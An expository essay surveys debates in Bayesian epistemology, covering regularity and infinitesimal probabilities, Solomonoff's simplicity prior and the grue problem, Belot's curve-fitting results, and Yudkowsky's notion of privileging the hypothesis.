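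Parker, in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, replies that Williamson was comparing physical events rather than the sets that represent them. Williamson's pairing matches the first toss in A with the first toss in B, the second with the second, and so on. The toss before B begins is not part of B, just as a person's lunch is not part of their winning the lottery, even though one could describe the win as "winning and having tuna, or winning and not having tuna". Parker seems right. The number of sequences in a set does not by itself determine how probable the event is, so counting them cannot refute the claim that two events are physically alike.

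Vieri Benci, Leon Horsten and Sylvia Wenmackers make a subtler objection. The tosses in a model can be numbered from the start of A or from the start of B. The run that starts the numbering has the same probability either way, but that does not make A and B equally probable in a single model that covers both. Parker accepts the general point, but replies that the physical likeness of A and B is a reason for any accurate model to give them the same probability. A regular model must instead make B twice as probable as A.

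His case for requiring equality has two premises. The laws of physics are the same at all times and places, and the chance of an event depends only on those laws and on the local circumstances, described without reference to date or position. So events that differ only in when or where they happen have the same chance. If degrees of belief should match known chances, a reasoner should be equally confident in A and B.

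Defenders of regularity can reject the premise about local circumstances without contradiction, as Thomas Hofweber does. But then the chance of a run of heads can depend on whether we think of it as part of a longer run.

Parker also discusses an argument that uses a circle instead of an eternal coin. A random process picks a point on the circle. Separately, we mark one point, then the point one radian (about 57 degrees) further round, and so on forever. The marks never return to an earlier point, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Rotating the whole set of marks by one radian moves each mark to the next, so the rotated set is the original set without its first point. If the random process favours no direction, the two sets have equal probability. But the original set is the rotated set plus that first point, so the first point must have probability zero. A defender of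 regularity therefore has to deny that any random process could be perfectly symmetrical around a circle. Parker admits that no physical principle guarantees that such a process is possible, but he thinks intuitions about the meaning of zero are not enough to show that it is impossible.

### Easwaran's case against hyperreal belief

Easwaran thinks the problem in the coin case comes from having too many numbers. Williamson's original argument included a second coin, which someone starts tossing one second after the first. An endless run of heads with this coin has the same form as A and the same timing as B. Easwaran suggests that B is more probable than A, while the second coin's run is neither more nor less probable than either. Hyperreal numbers can't represent this, because whenever two of them differ, one is larger. If B's number is larger than A's, the number for the second coin's run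 can't equal both, so it must be larger or smaller than at least one of them.

It is also hard to say which infinitesimal probability an endless run of heads should get. The chance of n heads in a row is 1/2ⁿ, so one candidate is 1/2ᴺ, where N is an infinitely large number of tosses. Heads on all N tosses guarantees heads on every finitely numbered toss, so the endless run must have a probability of at least 1/2ᴺ. But for any infinitesimal, one can choose an infinitely large N for which 1/2ᴺ is greater. The probability of the endless run would then have to be greater than every infinitesimal but less than every positive real number, which is impossible.

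A defender could say that the reasoner has some infinitesimal degree of belief in A without having calculated it. Easwaran's main argument is meant to rule this out too. He assumes that a person's degrees of belief are determined by physical facts, all of which real numbers can describe. If some of those degrees of belief were infinitesimal, there would have to be a function from real numbers to infinitesimals. But the standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether any such function exists unless they include the axiom of choice, under which certain selections from infinitely many sets exist even without a rule for making them. Easwaran finds it implausible that the link between brains and beliefs is so complex that its existence depends on this axiom. He concludes that no physical person has an infinitesimal degree of belief in an ordinary proposition, and that no rule of rationality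 could require one.

Someone who thinks that minds are not physical, or that some physical quantities are infinitesimal, can avoid this conclusion. Easwaran answers that regularity would be an odd reason to take a position on physics or the philosophy of mind. One might also object that Bayesians describe ideal reasoners, who need not resemble people. He replies that ordinary idealisations, such as perfect logical knowledge, remove human limitations, whereas infinitesimals add a structure that nothing physical has. This reply is the weaker part of his case, since a brain could not come close to holding exact real-valued beliefs about infinitely many propositions either. His argument still allows mathematicians to use infinitesimals as a tool for calculation.

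### Living with zeros

If some possible hypotheses must have probability zero, the arguments for regularity need answers. Easwaran's answers use parts of the Bayesian apparatus other than the single number for each hypothesis. Following Karl Popper and others, he does not define the probability of H given E as a ratio. Instead it is a basic quantity that must satisfy

P(H | E) × P(E) = P(H and E).

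When P(E) is zero, both sides of the equation are zero whatever the value of P(H | E), so the equation does not determine that value. A reasoner can then learn from evidence that had probability zero, and the probability of a hypothesis can rise from zero to any value. Easwaran adds that if people could never receive such evidence, a reasoner who fails to respond to it is not being stubborn.

He also denies that a bet must be fair just because its expected value is zero. A reasoner can turn down a promise because it can cost a dollar and can never earn one, without assigning the loss any positive probability. The usual argument that people should obey the laws of probability still works, because a set of fair bets that guarantees a loss will still guarantee one after each bet is adjusted slightly to look strictly favourable.

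Ranking every possible hypothesis above contradictions also takes more than a single probability for each. Easwaran suggests that A is more likely than B if P(A | A or B) is greater than P(B | A or B). If A is possible and B is a contradiction, the first is one and the second is zero, even when A itself has probability zero. Alternatively, one can rank an event above any event it strictly includes. In *Fair Infinite Lotteries*, DiBella also argues for a comparative version of regularity.

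Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, agrees that such proposals rank possible events above impossible ones, but gives a counterexample to show that they can still rank events wrongly. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, then proves that four claims cannot all be true:

- Rational degrees of belief are real numbers.
- Whether a rational person is more confident in A than in B depends entirely on which events include which and on that person's numerical degrees of belief, conditional or unconditional.
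- If a rational person's degree of belief in A given that A or B is true exceeds their degree of belief in B given the same thing, they are more confident in A than in B.
- For a lottery over the whole numbers, there are two particular, different ways of ranking the events, and a rational person could hold either.

Various philosophers have defended versions of the first three claims, and Thong argues that the claim about the lottery is at least plausible. The result is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid infinitesimals by relying on conditional probabilities and inclusion. They could insist that only one of the two rankings is rational, or accept that people's comparisons depend on something that neither their numbers nor the structure of the events determines. They could also give up real-valued degrees of belief, but that would take them back towards infinitesimals.

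Hájek rejects the arguments for regularity and argues that strict coherence is untenable because regularity conflicts with the Bayesian theory of rational choice. Such a conflict arises easily if payoffs have no upper limit. Suppose it is possible, though extremely unlikely, that ordering soup will bring an infinite reward, and equally possible that ordering salad will. If regularity requires a positive real probability for both, the two orders have the same infinite expected value, and the diner's preference for soup makes no difference. A defender could refuse to count infinite rewards as possible, but that is hard to reconcile with keeping an open mind about everything else.

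Greco (2025) objects in *Humility and Complexity* that regularity is feasible only for ideal reasoners who know every truth of logic. This objection does not depend on infinity. Someone who has not worked out whether a 200-digit number is prime cannot tell which answer is coherent and which is a disguised contradiction. As many people understand it, intellectual humility involves recognising such limits, so a rule that only a logically perfect reasoner could follow is a poor account of it.

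### What positive weight does not secure

Regularity is unnecessary for some kinds of learning and insufficient for others, though it is supposed to ensure that a reasoner can learn the truth. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot considers a coin whose chance of heads could be any real number from 0 to 1. After each toss, an observer has to name the most plausible value. An observer who always names the proportion of heads so far will never name an irrational value, because that proportion is always a fraction. Every other method also misses some values, because there are only countably many finite records of tosses and each method yields at most one value for each record.

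Still, the proportion of heads is practically certain to get as close to the true value as anyone likes. Bayesians can also get close to the true value with a prior that gives every exact value zero probability. For example, if the prior is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 700 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads, more than 95% of the posterior lies between 0.67 and 0.73.

For other questions, no method is guaranteed even to approach the truth. Suppose an observer sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and must keep guessing whether the proportion of zeros approaches one half in the long run. Every finite record is compatible with either answer. Belot proves that no method will settle on the right answer for every sequence.

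To see why, suppose some method could. We show it alternating zeros and ones until it answers yes, which it must eventually do because a sequence that alternated for ever would be fifty-fifty. We then show it only ones until it answers no, which it must also eventually do because a sequence that continued with ones for ever would not be fifty-fifty. Repeating these two steps produces a sequence on which the method changes its answer endlessly, so it never settles on the truth. A Bayesian who gives each answer a prior of one half, and says yes whenever that answer is the more probable, also fails on some sequences, even though both answers have plenty of weight.

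Bayesians who accept countable additivity are nonetheless certain in advance that they will succeed, because their convergence theorems imply that the sequences on which they would fail have a total probability of zero. *Bayesian Orgulity*, also by Belot, calls this a liability because it makes a kind of arrogance rationally required. *Deterministic Convergence and Strong Regularity* (2018) takes up a related complaint from the philosophers Clark Glymour and John Earman, that the theorems describe how Bayesians believe their probabilities will behave, not how they will behave. The certainty is also awkward for defenders of regularity, since failure is possible and so should have a positive probability by their own rule.

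Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, points out that Bayesians who reject countable additivity can escape the charge because they are free to doubt that their opinions will converge to the truth. For those who keep countable additivity, Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, accepts that the theorems need careful interpretation but thinks most of Belot's worry disappears if we consider learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. Nobody sees an endless sequence, and a long enough record will settle any question about the first billion digits.

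This is a good defence of Bayesian methods in practice, but the observer still cannot learn from it whether the whole sequence is fifty-fifty. In the later *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, Huttegger (2022) considers hypotheses that may stay beyond the reach of any finite investigation. He argues that standard probability theory cannot adequately represent this situation and proposes a nonstandard framework.

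## Which hypotheses should get more weight than others?

At most a million mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have a probability of one in a million or more, and in general at most n can each have a probability of 1/n or more. So whatever threshold above zero a reasoner picks, only finitely many on an infinite list of such hypotheses can reach it.

The probabilities of competing hypotheses can't add up to more than one, and this supports a weak preference for simplicity. An alphabet allows only finitely many statements of a hundred letters or fewer, so an infinite list must include longer and longer hypotheses. Beyond some length, every hypothesis must have a probability below one in a million.

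But the arithmetic doesn't determine the order of the list. The straight line y = x passes through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and so do the cubics y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) with c = 1, 2, 3 and so on. One reasoner gives the line a weight of 1/2, the first cubic 1/4, the second 1/8, and so on. Another starts with the cubics and puts the line in thousandth place, with a weight of 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰. Both sets of weights add up to one and shrink towards zero. A reasoner can put any finite number of complicated hypotheses ahead of a simple one, so anyone who wants the line to come first needs a reason beyond the arithmetic.

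### From Jeffreys to Solomonoff

Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys made the preference for simpler laws a postulate. Jeffreys later summed up their view as "the simpler laws have the greater prior probabilities". *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (Mattei, 2019) traces the Bayesian comparison of models to papers Wrinch and Jeffreys wrote between 1919 and 1923.

The postulate solves a problem with Laplace's rule. After a hundred black ravens, the rule gives a probability of 101/102 that the next one is black. But it spreads prior belief evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens, so the law that all ravens are black has a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. Hutter (2009) calls this the zero prior problem in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*.

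Jeffreys gave the special value a probability of its own. According to Mattei, Jeffreys thought his most important contribution to statistics was the idea of "putting half the probability into a constant being 0" and spreading the other half over a range of values. For ravens, this means putting half the prior on the law that all ravens are black and spreading the rest evenly over the other proportions. The likelihood of n black ravens in a row is 1 under the law and averages 1/(n + 1) under the alternatives. The posterior of the law is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11/12 after ten ravens.

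Jeffreys's device favours one exact law over a range of alternatives, but it does not measure how simple the law is. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a general measure. He represented each hypothesis as a program, a string of zeros and ones that makes a universal Turing machine print a sequence of observations. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can imitate any other. A program of length L bits gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ.

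If every string is allowed as a program, these weights add up to infinity, because there are 2ᴸ strings of length L and so each length contributes a total weight of one. The remedy is to allow only a prefix-free set of programs, in which no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 add up to one. The set could not also include 01, because 01 begins with 0.

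To see why the total never exceeds one, imagine tossing a fair coin for ever and writing down a 0 or a 1 each time. The tosses begin with any given program of L bits with probability 2⁻ᴸ. They cannot begin with two different programs from the set, because the shorter would then be the beginning of the longer. So these events exclude one another, and their probabilities add up to at most one. This is the Kraft inequality:

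Σ 2⁻ᴸ⁽ᵖ⁾ ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over all the programs p in the set and L(p) is the length of p.

Suppose a 20-bit program prints zeros forever, and a 30-bit program prints a thousand zeros and then ones. The first has a weight of about one in a million and the second about one in a billion, since the ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Both programs fit a record of a thousand zeros, so seeing that record leaves the odds at 1,024 to one in favor of the first. If these were the only two programs, the next digit would be a zero with probability 1,024/1,025.

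Evidence can make up for extra length. A bit of evidence doubles the odds of one hypothesis against its rivals, so ten bits cancel a ten-bit difference in length. For example, a hypothesis may correctly predict each binary digit with certainty, while one that is ten bits shorter treats the digits as tosses of a fair coin. After ten digits the two are equally probable, and after twenty the odds favor the longer one by 1,024 to one.

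The prior probability of a record is the sum of the weights of all programs whose output begins with it. Hutter explains that short programs dominate this sum. The probability is therefore roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the record's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million ones, but a million random digits usually have no program much shorter than the digits themselves. Program length doesn't measure how many things a hypothesis describes, so whether unseen entities should count against it is a separate question.

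The rate of 2⁻ᴸ is also a choice. A reasoner could allow every string as a program and give each one a weight of 2⁻²ᴸ. The weights would again sum to one, but ten extra bits would now reduce a program's weight by a factor of about a million.

### What the weights achieve

Solomonoff's prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, meaning any hypothesis whose predictions a program can calculate, and gives more weight to simpler ones. Including them all follows Epicurus's principle of keeping every explanation that fits the observations, while favoring the simpler ones follows Ockham's razor.

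The prior also limits prediction error. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives a short proof for any predictor that averages the predictions of many hypotheses by weight. If a hypothesis has weight w, the average gives a record at least w times the probability that the hypothesis gives it, because this product is one of the terms in the average. A predictor's error can be measured in bits, counting one bit whenever it gave probability 1/2 to the digit that appeared, two bits for 1/4, three for 1/8 and so on. Taking logarithms then shows that the average's total error exceeds the hypothesis's by at most log₂(1/w) bits.

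For a weight of 2⁻³⁰, the limit is 30 bits, whether the record has a hundred digits or a billion. If a program with that weight predicts every digit correctly, the average can give the true next digit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 30 times.

This guarantee does not support simplicity in particular, since the proof requires only that w be above zero. The reasoner who put the straight line in thousandth place has a guarantee of the same form, with a limit of 1,000 bits for the line and one bit for the first cubic. Sterkenburg concludes that Solomonoff's prior is reliable because it covers so many hypotheses, and he sees no clear contribution from Ockham's razor. A defender can reply that shorter programs get tighter limits, which helps if the truth has a short program, but whether it does is the point in dispute.

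In a sense, every prior on a list of hypotheses is also a simplicity prior, because for any set of weights, one can design a prefix-free language in which heavier hypotheses have shorter descriptions. Such a language could describe the first cubic in one bit and the straight line in 1,000 bits. So Solomonoff's rule does little to constrain the weights until somebody chooses the language.

### Green and grue

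The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this problem in 1955 with an example about emeralds. Every emerald examined so far is green. That fits equally well with the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) uses January 1, 2030 as the date.

Goodman replied that the second hypothesis looks more complicated only because of our vocabulary. Something is "grue" if it is green before 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue before 2030 and green afterwards. People who had only these two words would state the second hypothesis as "all emeralds are grue". To state the first, they would have to say that emeralds are grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards.

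Suppose the shorter statement takes 20 bits in either language and the longer one takes 60. English speakers with a simplicity prior favour green emeralds by 2⁴⁰ to one, about a trillion to one. Speakers of the other language favour grue emeralds by the same odds. Until 2030, each new emerald is equally likely on both hypotheses, so observing it doesn't change either group's odds.

Defenders of simplicity priors usually answer with the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a constant c such that the lengths of the shortest descriptions of anything in the two languages differ by at most c bits, because a program in one language can start with a translator for the other. In the emerald example, each hypothesis's description length changes by 40 bits between languages, so 80 bits of evidence would offset both changes. Aaronson argues that vocabulary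 therefore matters less and less as learning problems grow. People who lacked the word "green" could define it once and then use it as often as they liked.

Languages can also differ in what they can express, and then the gap may be much larger. To someone who had never learned differential equations, Newton's mechanics might be a huge table of results, no simpler than the epicycles of ancient astronomy. Aaronson regards this as an objective deficiency in the person's mathematics, unlike an odd choice of colour words.

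The invariance theorem is much less helpful when the data are limited. Muhlstein proves that for any finite record, and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, some description language ranks those hypotheses in whatever order we like. This is consistent with the theorem. The constant stays fixed as data accumulate if we choose the two languages first, but if we choose the data first, we can then find a language that makes the constant as large as we like. Aaronson accepts that vocabulary could affect a prediction about the colour of emeralds, which is the prediction Goodman asked about.

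Requiring people to choose their language before seeing the data would stop them from inventing one afterwards in which their favourite hypothesis is short. It would not rule out languages with words like "grue" and "bleen", because a community could have used those words for centuries before it found an emerald.

Another reply is that some languages suit the world better than others. Aaronson compares the grue speakers to programmers whose language has no multiplication, only the function 17x − y − x² + 2xy. Anyone stuck with this language would use the function to define multiplication and then forget about it. He admits there is a real question about why green goes with "the grain of the world" and grue against it, but he thinks the question is about the world, so analyzing language won't answer it. This seems right, and it weakens the case for simplicity as a starting point, because if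 we know which words suit the world, we presumably learned it from experience.

We also can't pick the language that is itself simplest, because, as Muhlstein points out, each language is simplest by its own standard, since describing any other takes extra bits. Hutter, who supports Solomonoff's approach, called the search for "natural" universal machines the most important open problem in the field and probably the hardest. Seventeen years later, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) still describes dependence on a programming language as the theory's main limitation. It also reports a proposal by Ebtekar and colleagues to measure the length of programs that have access to all existing information.

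On that proposal, "green" would count as simple because people have written so much about green things. This fits how scientists judge simplicity, but it makes the prior depend on earlier learning. It also leaves open how people should have weighed hypotheses before they had that information.

### Beyond the reach of programs

Even with a fixed language, nobody can calculate Solomonoff's probabilities exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually print a given record. No general method can determine whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time will ever print anything more.

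Hilary Putnam argued in 1963 that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Sterkenburg gives a simple version of Putnam's proof. Given any program that predicts binary digits, a second program can build a sequence by writing down, at each step, a digit to which the first program gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because a program generates it, but the predictor never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2, however long it observes the sequence. A predictor that succeeds on every computable sequence must therefore be uncomputable.

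Supporters treat Solomonoff's prior as an ideal to approximate. One can run the shorter programs for a limited time, then raise the limits on length and time as more computing power becomes available. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes that computable functions can approximate the prior increasingly well. This is true of the estimated probability of a record, which can only rise as more programs are found that print it. But a prediction is the ratio of two such probabilities, and a ratio can go up or down while both of its terms rise. More computation therefore doesn't guarantee that the new prediction is closer to the ideal than the old one.

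Sterkenburg doubts that the ideal gives much guidance. Any computable predictor counts as an approximation to it for some choice of universal machine, and by Putnam's argument every such predictor fails on some computable sequence. He also reports a dilemma that the philosopher Sven Neth posed in 2023. Defenders of the ideal answer the worry about language by saying that different versions of the prior agree in the long run, and the worry about computability by saying that we can use approximations. But two computable approximations need not agree even in the long run, so defenders cannot rely on both answers.

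The prior also gives zero weight to some worlds, because most endless sequences of digits have no program that prints them. Sterkenburg repeats a joke by the statistician Mark Schervish, who saw no reason to think nature is limited to what statisticians can compute.

Often this does no harm. Endless tosses of a fair coin will almost certainly produce a sequence that no program can print. But the hypothesis that the coin is fair can be written as a short program, so it keeps substantial weight. The reasoner will then expect heads half the time, which is the best anyone could do. Muhlstein adds that no finite amount of data can distinguish a computable sequence from an uncomputable one.

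The zeros matter more if nature follows a definite rule that no program can follow. If a device always correctly indicated whether a given program would ever stop, someone with Solomonoff's prior could find a million of its answers correct and still give no weight to the hypothesis that it is always right. They could keep predicting well as long as some program matched the answers so far, but they would be certain that the device would eventually fail, which is the kind of closed-mindedness regularity was supposed to prevent.

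### Straight lines that favour a cubic

Some Bayesians think simpler theories gain an advantage from the evidence, even without a simplicity prior. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the usual argument. A flexible model can fit many possible data sets, so it spreads its probability thinly over them. A simpler model makes narrower predictions, so it may give a higher probability to the data we observe.

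This argument compares the whole family of lines with the whole family of cubics, so it is consistent with the earlier result that two hypotheses with equal likelihoods keep their original odds. The line y = x still gains nothing on any particular cubic that fits the same points equally well. But only one line passes through any two points, so the linear theory requires the third point to be on that line, while the cubic theory allows it to be anywhere. If all three points fall on a line, the linear theory should gain on the cubic theory.

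In *An Automatic Ockham's Razor for Bayesians?*, Belot accepts this argument when both families are finite or the simpler one has a single member, but he shows that it can fail for infinite families. In his example, a reasoner considers all polynomials with rational coefficients and gives each one a positive prior.

To see the difficulty, suppose the readings are exact, lines have a total weight of 0.5, and cubics have a total weight of 0.1, including 0.001 for the curve y = x³. Three different points on this curve lie on a straight line whenever their x values add up to zero. For example, at x = 100, 200 and −300, y is 1,000,000, 8,000,000 and −27,000,000, and all three points are on the line y = 70,000x − 6,000,000. There are infinitely many such trios, and no two lie on the same line, because a line can meet the cubic at no more than three points.

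The lines have a total weight of 0.5, so at most 500 of them can have a weight of 0.001 or more. Suppose the data are a trio on a line with less weight than that. They rule out every other line, so the linear family keeps less than 0.001 of the original weight. The cubic family still has at least 0.001, from y = x³ alone. The reasoner began with odds of five to one in favour of a line, but after seeing three collinear points thinks a cubic is more likely.

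Belot's proof also allows for measurement error. The lines can be divided into a finite group with nearly all of the lines' total weight and an infinite remainder with very little. This is always possible because the total is finite, so adding the weights one by one gets as close to it as we like after finitely many steps. A cubic eventually rises or falls much faster than any line, so far enough from the origin it is well above or below every line in the finite group. If one of those lines were the truth, a reading on the cubic there would require an enormous error. Some of the remaining lines would explain the reading better, but they have too little weight to matter.

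So for any such prior and any cubic, there is some distance r such that if the data are three collinear points on that cubic, and at least one has an x value more than r from zero, the cubic family ends up more probable than the linear one. Someone who believes in lines is betting that the third point will line up with the other two and, perhaps without noticing, that the points will lie close to one of the few lines that have nearly all the weight.

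Belot calls these data typical because the interval from −r to r has a finite length while the rest of the axis is infinite. This is questionable, since a region's length doesn't determine its probability. No countably additive probability can be spread evenly over an infinite axis, just as none can give every integer an equal chance. Any random process for choosing where to measure will therefore choose a point within some finite distance of the origin at least 99% of the time. If that distance is less than r, the data Belot calls typical will be rare.

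He points out that his reasoner has no opinion about where the measurements will be made, so the prior alone doesn't determine which data are typical. That is true in his model, but scientists usually know the range of their instruments, so they can choose a prior that gives reasonable weight to all the slopes that might matter within it.

The example with exact readings works even over short distances, since y = x³ has infinitely many suitable trios between x = −1 and x = 1. But in it, two almost identical lines count as rivals, and the data rule one of them out completely. With ordinary measurement errors, many similar lines would fit the points nearly as well, and their weights would be added together. Belot has shown that the evidence does not automatically favour simplicity, but not that scientists should often expect it to favour a cubic when their points form a line.

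The limit on how many hypotheses can have a large weight also rules out some simplicity priors. In *Curve-Fitting for Bayesians?*, Belot considers someone who always chooses the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the data. No ordinary prior can reproduce this rule. If y = x² has a positive weight δ, only finitely many lines can have a weight of δ or more, but infinitely many lines cross the parabola at two points. Given most of these pairs of points as data, a Bayesian will therefore think the parabola more probable than the line, although the rule chooses the line.

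One solution is to use infinitesimals, giving each line a weight of ε, each quadratic ε/2, each cubic ε/3 and so on. But this brings back problems like Dubins's. Belot describes a reasoner who thinks there is a one in six chance that a die landed on six, but who becomes almost certain that it did after learning which ticket won a lottery, whichever ticket it was. Another solution is to start out certain that the curve is a straight line and keep a second prior to use if the data show that it isn't. Belot calls people who do this "absolutely mad", since they would stake their lives on a straight line before seeing any data.

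### Can a preference for simplicity be justified?

In the most developed recent defence of simplicity, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) argues that people should trade some fit for simplicity because this gives them a guarantee about their errors. He does not claim that the truth is probably simple. His example is a program that learns to recognise sea bass in underwater photographs. It uses photographs that people have labelled to choose a rule for labelling new ones. The theory assumes that the old and new photographs are independent draws from the same unknown source.

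If the learner can choose from a very flexible set of rules, some rule may fit the sample by luck. Statisticians measure this flexibility by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule labels every number between some a and b "yes" and all others "no". These rules can label two numbers in all four ways, but none can label the outer two of three numbers "yes" and the middle one "no", so their VC dimension is two. When the VC dimension is finite and the sample is large enough, every rule's error rate in the sample will probably be close to its true error rate.

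Some sets of rules, such as those based on polynomials of any degree, have infinite VC dimension. The learner can divide such a set into classes, for instance by degree, and give each class a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of the class and shrinks as the sample grows. The learner then picks the rule with the lowest sum of sample error and penalty. With high probability, the true error of the chosen rule is no greater than this sum, however complicated the truth is.

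Sterkenburg argues that people should want this guarantee and must trade fit for simplicity to get it. He admits he has not proved that no other method could provide it, though he finds it hard to imagine one. The philosopher John Norton objects to such arguments because he thinks appeals to simplicity stand in for facts about the subject. He thinks ranking curves by degree works only where lower degrees correspond to stronger or more probable processes. Sterkenburg replies that preferring simple hypotheses can be a clever strategy even if the world is complex. A straight line fitted to only ten noisy points may predict better than a polynomial of degree nine, even if the true curve has degree nine, because ten noisy points are too few to estimate such a curve accurately.

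This is a good reason to use simple rules when data are scarce, but it does not show that simple hypotheses are more probable. The learner can choose the line without believing that the truth is a line. The guarantee is also about classes of rules, which the learner has to choose before seeing the sample. Sterkenburg agrees that the theory gives no absolute advice to prefer linear rules to quadratic ones.

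The theory is also limited by its assumption that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Aaronson says that it describes a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems, but not Einstein, who made predictions about phenomena unlike anything people had yet observed. Hypotheses about unobserved things often concern such unfamiliar phenomena, so a guarantee about similar cases may not apply to them.

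*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) is more sceptical. It calls "simplicity" vague and asks whether using it to choose a single hypothesis leads to good decisions. A Bayesian can avoid part of this criticism by keeping several hypotheses and weighting their predictions, but still needs a reason for the weights.

That reason could come from evidence about a particular field. In *Solomonoff induction*, Sterkenburg discusses experiments by Mingard and colleagues (2025) on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting many numerical settings. When the researchers chose the settings at random, the networks tended to compute functions with short descriptions, as measured by a standard method of compressing data. If real data tend to have short descriptions of the same kind, this could help explain why such networks learn well. Sterkenburg thinks the finding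 may be significant, but sees it as evidence about one particular preference for simplicity. He thinks the next step is to find out which kinds of data suit that preference.

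## When does one possibility among many deserve attention?

*Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) describes how people who search for lost hikers and hunters decide which possibilities to check first. Planners divide a search area into segments and estimate the probability that the missing person is in each. They also give some probability to the "rest of the world", everywhere outside the search area, but send nobody there.

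The rest of the world then has some probability but gets no attention, which can be sensible for a while. Suppose the planners give it 17%, the average in Hill's study, and searchers cover the whole search area with a method that finds four out of five people who are there. If they find nobody, the 83% for the search area shrinks to a fifth of that, or 16.6%, while the 17% for outside stays the same. The person is now slightly more likely to be outside than inside, so the searchers should probably look further afield. If the planners had started at 5%, the same failed search would have raised the probability of being outside to only 21%. Hill reports that long delays in finding someone most often happen because the person had left the area and the planners extended the search too late.

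### A murder in a town of a million

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on reasoning and artificial intelligence, uses the phrase "privileging the hypothesis" for singling out one possibility without any evidence that favours it over the others. In his essay *Privileging the Hypothesis*, police in a town of a million people are investigating a stabbing with no fingerprints or witnesses. One detective admits that the detectives have no idea who did it, but suggests considering a resident named Mortimer Q. Snodgrass because he could have done it.

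If each of a million residents is equally likely to be the killer, the odds against Mortimer are 999,999 to one. About 20 bits of evidence would multiply the odds of his guilt by 1,048,576, making them roughly even. Another seven bits would raise them past 100 to one in favour of his guilt. A detective who starts with Mortimer's name and then looks for proof has skipped most of the evidence needed against him. The detective still needs that evidence, though it could include something a court would not accept, such as an informant's hearsay.

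Yudkowsky makes the same point with a billion boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A detector always beeps at the box with the diamond and has a 50% chance of beeping at an empty one, so each beep is one bit of evidence. After 27 independent tests, the detector will have beeped every time at only about seven empty boxes, along with the one that holds the diamond. After four more tests, a box that has set off the detector every time has about a 68% chance of holding the diamond. So narrowing a billion boxes to ten or fewer takes 27 bits, and making a good guess among those takes only four more.

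People who overlook the first stage can badly misread later evidence. In the essay, three detectives each name someone they hate. Mortimer has brown hair, Frederick has black hair, and Helen is blonde. A witness then reports that the killer had brown hair, and the police conclude that it was Mortimer because he is the only one of their three suspects who fits. If 400,000 residents have brown hair, the report has only raised his probability from one in a million to one in 400,000.

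### Doubt that lands on an outsider

Doubts that have nothing to do with a hypothesis can also make it seem more plausible. In Yudkowsky's example, a creationist points to a dispute about part of evolutionary theory and says that since nobody knows which theory is right, maybe a designer created living things. But the biologists are only unsure which evolutionary account is correct, and their uncertainty does not favour a designer over any of those accounts.

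Suppose a biologist gives 60% to the leading account of how an organ evolved, 39.9% to rival evolutionary accounts, and 0.1% to everything else. That 0.1% is split equally among a hundred possibilities, including intelligent design. Then a fossil turns up that is five times less probable on the leading account than on any of the alternatives. The leading account falls to about 23%, and its evolutionary rivals rise to about 77%. Intelligent design rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 52,000. It would gain on the evolutionary rivals only if the fossil were more probable on intelligent design than on them.

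Yudkowsky's other main example is more contentious. Quantum mechanics describes a particle as having several possible measurement results at once, but an observer sees only one. Some physicists add a rule, called collapse, that removes the others. On the many-worlds view, there is no collapse, and every result occurs in a separate branch of reality. It is unclear how this view can account for the Born rule, which gives the probability of each result. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson mentioned this gap when defending single-world theories. Yudkowsky answered that there must be a trillion better ways to fill it than adding collapse, which he thinks is unlike any other law of physics.

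In comments on the essay, one reader objected that nearly everyone had believed in a single world until recently, so the idea was not an arbitrary one to consider. Similarly, an old tradition that Troy stood on a certain spot is a reason to consider that spot. Widespread belief is evidence, although a thousand people who all learned something from the same textbook provide little more of it than one. Another reader argued that many-worlds makes no predictions without the Born rule, so the experimental successes of quantum mechanics cannot count as evidence for it. Both objections dispute Yudkowsky's starting weights, not his rule.

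### What happens when a possibility has a name

An ideal Bayesian could think about Mortimer all day without becoming any more suspicious of him, but people seem to find this harder. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every hundred failures each branch would cause. Some saw a tree with only three named branches, but the instructions told everyone that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the average answers.

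| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | First short tree (29 students) | Second short tree (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | not shown |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | 7.3% |
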